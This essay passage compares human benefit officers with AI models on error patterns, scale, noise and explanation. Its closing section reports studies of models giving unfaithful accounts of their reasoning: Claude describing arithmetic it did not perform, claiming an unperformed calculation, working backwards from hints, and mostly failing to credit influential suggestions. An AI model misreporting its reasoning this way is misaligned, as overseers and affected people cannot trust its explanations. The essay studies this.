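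The researchers discovered the problem because one of their methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, given a patient who died and one who survived, the network would assign the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a weighted sum. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients because, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma error, they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe. They chose the weighted sum, in which they could correct the error by changing the weight for asthma.

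Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with a more accurate type of model that people can still read. Their data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

The housing authority could make this mistake. Suppose officers have always telephoned claimants over 75 and corrected their forms before investigators checked the claims. The records would show few bad claims in that group, and a model trained on them would learn to rate those claims as reliable. If the authority then stopped the calls because of those ratings, the errors would return.

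The asthma case shows what happens to any learner with too little information, so it does not establish that people understand causes and models do not. A doctor who had only the table of records would probably have drawn the same wrong conclusion. The researchers recognised the error because they knew about asthma from elsewhere, whereas the 1990s models had only a few dozen columns of data. Today's language models still learn by fitting patterns, but their training text includes medical textbooks, so some of those patterns are in statements about causes. The fault-lines paper, however, reports that models do much worse when asked about unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. This is the right sort of evidence, although such results go out of date quickly.

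### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an ambitious attempt to make a language model behave like a person. Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1, trained further on text records of 160 psychological experiments, which contain more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and has to learn which is better.

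The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and measured the probability Centaur gave to each choice those people made. Their scores work out at a geometric mean of about 64%, compared with 57% for models psychologists had built for particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, and it improved on plain Llama in logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training. After the extra training, the network's internal values also predicted brain activity better in people doing one of the tasks, although nobody had trained it on brain data.

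Critics soon asked whether Centaur followed the tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks on which it had done especially well and deleted the instructions. In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When only the list of past choices remained, it did so on two. A system that understood its instructions should have answered "J" every time, so Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur was exploiting statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. But its predictions got worse when information was removed, so it had been using some of that information.

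Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of this test on smaller models they had trained in the same way. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained when they removed parts of the text. Without the instructions, 84% remained across 27 experiments. But when they also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. Liu and Ding's result therefore holds for instructions, but the models relied heavily on the content of the task. Oh and Gobet caution that predicting choices does not explain how people make them.

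Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout a task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur did less well when it had to continue from its own earlier choices. In a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, it kept to the old rule far more often than people do. However, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can apply to real people. The tasks were close to Centaur's training and gave no feedback, and the paper recommends returning to human participants for less familiar tasks.

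*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) raises much the same objection to Centaur as Hoffman raised to models of experts, that producing the same results as people does not show that a model uses the same process. People can keep about three or four items in working memory, and the items fade, whereas Centaur has the whole session available as text, and nothing fades. People also adjust their expectations after each reward, while Centaur's weights stay fixed throughout the task. This second contrast is less clear-cut, because a network with fixed weights can still compute something different after each new result it reads. Da Pelo and colleagues also gave ordinary language models some information about one task and got predictions roughly as good as Centaur's, but the comparison is loose because they had to estimate the probabilities differently.

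The models that a housing authority could buy are not trained to imitate people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using data from 208,021 participants. This training made the models worse at predicting human choices in almost every comparison. The effect was small, but in one family of models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.16 over four generations. A likely reason is that developers reward correct answers, and people's answers are often wrong. Behaving less like people may therefore be a sign of better reasoning, so it would be a mistake to measure understanding by resemblance to people.

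### Concepts learned from text

The first and third rows of the table imply that someone who has only read about the world lacks proper concepts of it. Several studies have compared how people and models arrange concepts, usually by asking both to rate how similar things are. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of colours and of spoken consonants reproduced patterns found in human ratings, although the model had never seen a colour or heard a sound. Apparently people's descriptions of colours contain enough information to reconstruct how colours relate.

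Models' concepts match people's imperfectly, with gaps where one might expect them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined concepts derived from a Llama model and found that they diverged from human judgements on dimensions that depend on vision. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five language models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but size accounted for only about 16% of the variation in similarity. Space was the most distinct dimension for people, and whether a thing is alive was the most distinct for the models. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* found a close but imperfect match for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and differences between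 individual people were hard to reproduce.

These studies weaken the argument that text cannot supply the content of a concept, although a supporter of the fault-lines paper can say that they show only more surface agreement, because ratings are outputs. As Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, people also learn a great deal from language. Most housing officers, for example, have never been evicted. They know what eviction involves from other people's accounts, which they combine with their own experience of having a home, of cold and of worry. A model has the accounts but not the experience, and we don't yet know how much that matters for deciding a claim well.

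### What a mathematical proof shows

A mathematical proof has since provided a hard test of the claim that language models only continue text plausibly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

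Such a check rejects any step that merely looks right. The fault-lines paper allows that outside mechanisms can keep a model's output tied to the facts, so one could argue that the checker supplied the concern for truth and Claude supplied only the text. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But a checker can only reject bad steps, and no one could arrive at a proof of this length by submitting plausible text until something passed. Something in the process had to find steps that were both new and valid. If "plausible continuation" includes finding such steps, the phrase no longer describes a limitation. The fault-lines paper's claim that these models lack any genuine reasoning is now very hard to defend.

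This removes the general objection that a language model cannot follow a long argument to a correct conclusion. Applying the housing benefit rules to agreed facts takes a much shorter argument of the same sort. But judging a person differs from solving a mathematical problem, which comes with everything needed to solve it. Our tenant's file may leave out the one fact that matters, as the pneumonia records did, and a proof checker would not detect the omission. Somebody may have to go and ask whether her former partner still lives with her.

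Some questions about people also have no single correct answer. Solove and Matsumi contrast a defendant's guilt, which is a matter of fact, with the length of a sentence, which depends on what we think punishment is for. They add that predictions about people can be impossible to verify, because acting on a prediction changes what happens next. Predictions about whether a number is prime don't have this problem, because they can't change the answer.

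In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education where they had this information, and sometimes a clinical diagnosis. This hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. The choices came from laboratory tasks, so the finding may not carry over to benefit claims, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model can learn much about a person from a short profile.

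### Mechanism, understanding and stake

Writers who call machine decisions fundamentally different from human judgement often treat three independent claims as one: that a model works by a different mechanism, that it understands nothing, and that it has no stake in the outcome.

The claim about mechanism is testable and largely true. Researchers can inspect a network's memory and weights, and they have found clear differences from people. But these differences may not matter for the task. Da Pelo and colleagues note that an aeroplane flies by quite different means from a bird. They reasonably conclude that it cannot explain how birds fly, but it is still flying. The mechanism is crucial if the authority wants a theory of how officers think, but if it wants correct decisions, the mechanism matters mainly as a clue to where the model might fail.

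We can test whether a model understands a claim if we say what understanding would enable it to do. Someone who understands why asthmatic patients survived can say what would happen if the hospital stopped treating them. We could give a model the patient records and an account of how the hospital treats asthma, ask about sending these patients home, then change the account and see whether the answer changes as it should. The fault-lines paper calls for tests of this kind, including cases where familiar correlations break down or where the right response is to withhold judgement. People and models can both do better or worse on such tests, so the difference is one of degree. Some people use "understanding" to mean a conscious experience of grasping something, and no test of performance could settle whether a model has that. If we define the word so that only living things qualify, models lack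 understanding by definition, as Economos warned.

Whether a decision-maker has a stake in the outcome does not depend on its ability. If the authority wrongly refuses the tenant, she may lose her home, and the officer may face a complaint or a reprimand, or lose sleep over it. The developers may retrain the model, which changes what it does next time, but it has no job, money or reputation of its own to lose. We can establish this from how the authority and the law treat the model, without any experiment. In what they stand to lose, the officer and the model differ in kind, in Adler's sense, and the Riemann proof did not reduce that difference. Nobody currently knows how to test whether anything matters to the model itself. An officer may care very little about a claim, but her employer can give her a reason to be careful by threatening to dismiss her.

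## Patterns of error and the effect of scale

Even with care, the officer and the model will both sometimes refuse a tenant who qualifies. If each gets 5% of claims wrong, claimants may still fare very differently, because one may make mistakes more or less at random while the other's mistakes always affect the same sort of person.

### Noise between judges

An officer who distrusts every self-employed claimant makes errors that always lean the same way. Noise, by contrast, is unwanted variation between judgements of like cases, so that the result depends on who handles the file. American immigration judges provide an example. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research project that compiles court data, compares judges' decisions over six years. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, the highest rate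 was 92.4% and the lowest 2.6%.

Not all of that gap is noise. TRAC cautions that a judge's rate also depends on the applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers and whether they are in detention, and the mix of cases varies between judges. The gap is also between the extremes in each court, so two typical judges would differ by less. But caseloads alone are unlikely to explain a gap of over 90 percentage points within one court. The Texas bail study, which did match similar cases, also found that magistrates disagreed a great deal.

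A scoring model applies one fixed formula, so it has no noise of this kind. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that rates recorded speech. Human raters' average scores for clarity ranged from 3.74 to 4.85, whereas the software's ratings are not affected by fatigue or shifting standards over several weeks. The paper adds that this stability does not guarantee accuracy.

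Language models are less stable than scoring models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers. When a model judged the same answers again, it agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different models agreed 76% of the time. Earlier studies of people making similar comparisons reported agreement of 66% to 81%. An authority that used several language models would therefore bring back some of the noise it had hoped to remove.

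### Error consistency

To find out whether two deciders make the same mistakes, we have to compare them case by case. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this called error consistency. It takes the share of cases in which two deciders are right or wrong together, and discounts the agreement that we would expect from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

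Suppose that the officer and the model are each right about 95% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of claims and both wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.905. Suppose a check of old claims shows that they were actually right or wrong together in 94% of cases. Then

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A κ of 0 means no more overlap in errors than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the two are wrong about exactly the same claims. Here, a κ of 0.37 means that both are wrong about 2% of claims, eight times as many as if their errors were independent.

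Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. A standard network called ResNet-50 had a κ of only 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with a network modelled on the brain. The networks evidently recognised objects differently from people. Similar errors would be weaker evidence of similar methods, because two deciders can fail on the same cases for different reasons, much as Hoffman argued about experts and formulas.

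Those networks are now old, and the results for language models are more mixed. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares people's and models' wrong answers to puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model made small changes to a program for the correct rule, with the aim of producing exactly that answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers.

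The programs suggest that people and models go wrong in similar ways. Both tend to adopt rules that are too simple or that fit only some of the examples. The commonest mistake for both was to tie the rule to the wrong feature, such as colouring the rightmost shape red when the rule was to colour the odd one out. But they failed on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates on each puzzle and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. (The model figures are somewhat flattering, because three of the four "models" were the same one with different amounts of computing effort.)

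*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast on elementary tasks. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about pictures, while models did the opposite. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail and tested people on a larger set, so only the order of difficulty across subjects can be compared. In the final test, questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three solved.

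However, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that AI and human errors in everyday reasoning match closely. For 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, one small model's answers correlated with individual people's answers about as well as those people's first answers correlated with the ones they gave when they saw the questions again. The size of the difference between AI and human error patterns apparently depends on the task, and none of these studies used benefit claims.

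LeGris and colleagues suggest that success rates reveal differences in degree, while errors can reveal differences in kind. By Adler's definition, however, different errors are not enough to show a difference in kind. An officer who is good with business accounts and one who is good with complicated households will make mistakes on different claims, although neither has a property that the other lacks altogether. Because the model's errors differ from people's, a manager cannot predict where it will fail from her own sense of which claims are difficult.

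### Mistakes that models share

An authority that distrusts one model may gain less than it expects from asking another company's model for a second opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the corresponding figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More worryingly, the more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

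*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a legal setting. The study gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. The test itself caused some of the shared failures, because a few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the researchers had not supplied.

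Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). Chen's statistical model predicted 2.3%, based on how often pairs of models failed together. Seventeen is a small number, but the low end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is still above the prediction.

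The most dramatic comparison with people is less well supported. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from a 2014 paper and not measured on the same questions. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if the models had nothing in common.

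Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Suppose 20 firms are filling the same sort of job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview at all. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all 20 firms would interview the same people.

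Some of those applicants may be unsuitable for the job, and a shared model also has advantages for applicants. In a fuller simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The number of applications a person had time to send also mattered less. Our tenant gets neither benefit, because she can apply to only one housing authority.

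### One model and 100,000 claims

Suppose the authority receives 100,000 claims a year. With an error rate of 5%, it makes 5,000 mistakes whether many officers decide the claims or one model decides them all. But if somebody asks for a second decision, a different officer is more likely to correct the mistake than the same model is.

| Who decides the claim again | Wrong both times, as a share of all claims | Number of claims |
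|---|---|---|
| An officer whose errors are independent of the first officer's | 0.25% | 250 |
| An officer whose errors overlap with the first officer's (κ = 0.37) | 2% | 2,000 |
| The same scoring model, with the same data | 5% | 5,000 |

The first row probably understates how often officers make the same mistakes, since they share training and guidance and find some of the same claims difficult. The second may be more realistic, since people in the image experiment had a κ of 0.33, although recognising pictures is a very different task. Even so, a second officer would correct 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes, while rerunning the scoring model would correct none.

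A language model falls in between, because it may answer differently the second time. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and scored models on whether they answered four related questions correctly on every attempt. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time. Rerunning the model would therefore expose some of its mistakes, but the authority would still have to work out which answer was correct.

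Repetition is most serious when the errors fall on one group. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants do seasonal work, and the model treats irregular wages as a sign of undeclared income. It refuses all 1,000 this year and again next year. Their claims are only 1% of the total, so the authority can truthfully report that its model is 95% accurate. Some officers would make this mistake too, but not all, so a seasonal worker would have some chance of a correct decision.

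One clear advantage of a single model, as Coglianese and Lai point out, is that correcting it may be easier than retraining a large number of officials. Changing one weight can be enough to stop 1,000 wrongful refusals. A repeated error also leaves a pattern that statistical audits can detect, so the authority may have had reason to foresee it.

But whoever controls the model can make decisions harsher just as easily. In the American immigration courts, by comparison, judges granted asylum in over half of cases a few years ago and denied it in 94% in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). In the last two fiscal years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, about 38% of the number serving at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and the government appointed many new ones. Of the 130 judges who had decided cases throughout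 the previous six years, three-quarters had become more likely to refuse. Changes in policy and in the cases may explain part of this. Human decision-makers can evidently become more uniform too, but here it involved years of change and hundreds of departures, whereas a housing authority could lower its model's threshold for refusal in an afternoon.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015, the government automatically compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records to find overpayments. Benefits depended on what somebody earned each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, so the scheme spread the recorded income evenly across fortnights. This was a simple calculation called income averaging, not machine learning.

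Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight, then stopped work and correctly claimed a benefit. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income was $1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight for which she had reported nothing. The scheme would then calculate a debt she didn't owe. An expert who advised the later inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings, which many students and people without standard full-time jobs do not have. A calculation that worked for people with steady wages therefore failed for a whole class of people.

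Mortgage Business reports that the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered over $750 million from 381,000 people. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by a later government, refers to more than 500,000 victims. These figures count different things, but each is far larger than one careless officer could have caused.

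A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described income averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable". The Commission also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

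Some people appealed and won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt and left the calculation in use for everybody else. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court found it unlawful. In 2020, the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging.

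Scale alone does not explain Robodebt, because officials could have stopped the scheme years earlier. They also had a rule that anyone could read and check with a calculator. A model might learn an equivalent rule from old records without anyone writing it down, and the error could then take longer to find.

### When the law treats more as different

Courts sometimes accept that a large enough increase in quantity calls for a different rule. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. It relied on earlier cases in which people had lost constitutional protection for information they gave to a company. Another line of cases, summarised by JD Supra, held that drivers should not expect their movements on public roads to be private. On that view, the police merely got more of the information from phone records that they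 could already get by following somebody.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the government needed a warrant, at least for seven days or more of records (Dayanim, George and Walker, 2018). In a passage quoted by YubaNet, the majority objected that new technology allowed the government to track "not only Carpenter's location but also everyone else's", and for years. The New Republic notes that practical limits had previously prevented such surveillance. Following one suspect took officers and time, so the police could not follow everyone. Once tracking required far less of both, a rule that had been tolerable for one car on one day permitted mass surveillance, which nobody had previously had to consider.

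Besides relying on scale, the Court doubted that Carpenter had willingly shared his location and thought the information itself differed from that in the earlier cases, according to Privacy SOS. The decision concerns searches, so it does not settle how a housing authority should handle claims. But it shows that a court can reject the argument that a practice must be lawful because it is only more of something lawful. The seven-day mark is the sort of line across a continuum that Holmes defended.

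When one model decides every claim, the graded property in Economos's formula is the share of claims that a single decider handles. If a prejudiced officer handles a tenth of the claims, a seasonal worker she refuses can hope for a different answer from another officer. If one model handles all of them, the worker has no other decider to turn to, and the model's mistake becomes in effect the authority's policy. Scale therefore produces a difference in kind, but a superficial one, because the increase in the model's share explains it.

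This difference does not depend on how the model reaches its conclusions. A single officer who decided every claim in a small town would have the same power to exclude a group, and Robodebt did so using simple division. An authority can also remove the difference by sending disputed refusals to someone who does not use the model's score. A legal rule meant to prevent this harm should therefore depend on how many people are subject to the same decider and whether they can get an independent second decision, so it would not need to define artificial intelligence.

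## Giving reasons

To challenge the decision, our tenant needs to know why her claim was refused. Many people would say that an officer can tell her the reason, whereas a model can only produce a score or some plausible text. Psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether people can say why they made a decision, and computer scientists have more recently tested whether models can.

### People explaining their choices

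*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

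In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent and appearance attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. An officer who dislikes a claimant might similarly find her letter evasive, and then sincerely cite its evasiveness as the reason for refusing the claim.

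Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by relying on a general idea of what usually causes such choices, not by observing the process behind them. In one experiment, students read an extract from a novel with or without a description of a messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who read the extract without the description predicted much the same effect, so the first group's reports were apparently no better than an outsider's guess.

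If this theory is right, people explain themselves accurately when the real cause is noticeable and the kind they expect to matter. An officer who refuses a claim because the tenant's income is far above the limit will probably report that reason correctly. She is less likely to know that she was stricter because the file was the last one she handled in a long afternoon.

A Swedish experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to justify choices they had not made. Each of 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three rounds he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included suspicions voiced afterwards. When they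 missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

These results do not mean that an officer's reasons are usually invented. The shoppers had little basis for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings, whereas the officer has written criteria and notes from the time. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Early critics reanalysed a related experiment and found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to detect. For instance, a shopper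 could be right that she chose a pair because the knit looked finer, but not know why it looked finer.

### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is an observer's inability to follow how inputs led to an output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the American researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it in machine learning:

- Secrecy: the company that sold the authority its model may hide the weights from competitors, or the authority may hide them from people who would game the system.
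- Lack of training: reading code is a specialist skill that the tenant, her lawyer and probably the officer do not have.
- A mismatch with human reasoning: a model that optimises over a great many variables at once does not work in steps that a person would recognise as reasons, so even a specialist with full access may be unable to explain a result.

A court can order disclosure to overcome secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for a lack of training. Neither removes the mismatch, so the authority would have to choose a simpler model or accept an approximate explanation. A large neural network has all three problems, but the scoring model from our example has mainly the first two, because a specialist who has its 300 weights can work out exactly what each variable contributed.

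A model can also withhold its reasoning. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 test items meant to draw that reasoning out. No other model in the comparison did so on any of them. The figure is very high partly because the researchers derived the category from GPT-5's own responses.

Human officers are opaque too, because they can withhold their reasons or hide them behind jargon, and no specialist can find those reasons by examining their neurons.

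### Models explaining their answers

People can ask a language model to explain its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares one such explanation with what researchers found inside the network when a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

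The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since Claude's answer was a reasonable account of how somebody might add two numbers.

Claude's explanation was more accurate when it worked out the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found the intermediate step it described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led there. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the missing trace does not prove that Claude skipped the calculation. It also says that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours, which means a housing authority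 could not do this for every refusal.

A simpler test resembles the stocking study. Researchers add a hint to a question and, in the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this test to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

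Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a tenant who received only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact rates depend on the method of classification.

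*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that mentioning the hint is not the same as being honest about reasoning. Written reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer without naming everything that affected the answer, and a model may mention a hint that made no difference.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, dealt with the second problem by counting both kinds of mistake. They asked a model a question together with a user's suggested answer, then asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the other four, they counted the suggestion as influential. The model made a mistake if it failed to credit an influential suggestion or credited one that was not influential.

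None of the 11 leading commercial models they tested came close. When a suggestion influenced their answers, nine credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases, including 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but also credited the suggestion in 23% of cases where it had made no difference. But such influence was fairly rare. Even on questions about popular misconceptions, wrong suggestions swayed these models at most 11.8% of the time.

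Training improved the disclosures considerably. The researchers replaced the last line of each answer from four smaller models with a true statement about whether the suggestion had mattered, then trained the models on the corrected answers. One model's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.50. When they trained it to acknowledge the influence only in its working, the score for its final answers stayed at chance. The models had far fewer parameters than the commercial ones and the questions had short factual answers, so the method might not work as well for a benefit claim.

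People and models both give after-the-fact explanations that can sound sincere and plausible but be wrong. None of the 52 shoppers, for example, named the real influence on their choice. People and models differ in accuracy only by degree, and it's not clear which do better, since nobody has compared officers and models on the same decisions.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that if people's explanations are so fallible, it may be unfair to demand much better ones of machines. They accept that transparency matters, but think some proposals for regulating AI rest on an exaggerated idea of how transparent people are.

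Zerilli and colleagues base their argument on the purpose of a justification. When a tribunal asks an officer why she refused a claim, it expects her to say what she believed and what she was trying to do. She might answer that she believed the tenant's partner still lived there and was applying the rule on joint income. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. The tribunal does not ask for a scan of the officer's brain, which would not help it. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a model's decision should similarly say which facts counted and what the decision was meant to achieve, without describing the model's internal workings.

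This argument is persuasive against a rule that would require the authority to publish every weight, but it doesn't show that we should accept the same accuracy from a model's explanations as from an officer's. A systematic mistake in a model's explanations could mislead every claimant in the area. A model is also much easier to check, because the authority can delete the tenant's previous address from the file and run the model again, whereas an officer cannot forget an address she has read. It may be reasonable to ask for more accuracy where it is easier to provide.

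### Reasons as commitments

Another reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that we want reasons from officials for more than what they tell us about causes. In his article *Giving Reasons* (1995), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. If the officer writes "refused because your income is above the limit", her reason applies to everyone whose income is above it. She has therefore committed herself to refusing them too, unless she can point to a relevant difference.

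Once the officer has given a reason for the refusal, others can hold her to it. At an appeal, the tenant's lawyer might ask why she paid another claimant with the same income a month earlier. She then has to identify a difference between the cases, correct one of the decisions or admit that the reason was not a good one. The stated reason need not have caused the refusal. Even if she refused because she was in a bad mood, others can test the reason on file against the law and the facts, and it limits what she can do next.

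The reply also has a limit, because the officer from the earlier example, who dislikes people from certain streets, could find an acceptable reason for each refusal and overlook the same defect in claims from elsewhere. But giving a reason commits her to applying it consistently, and a comparison with claims from other streets may show that she did not.

Whether a model could be bound in this way is partly a matter of experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict what a model will do when the input changes. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The proposed explanation was that it had relied on two labels in the code, "max" and "min", instead of following the arithmetic. If so, neutral labels should prevent the mistake. With the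 labels "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

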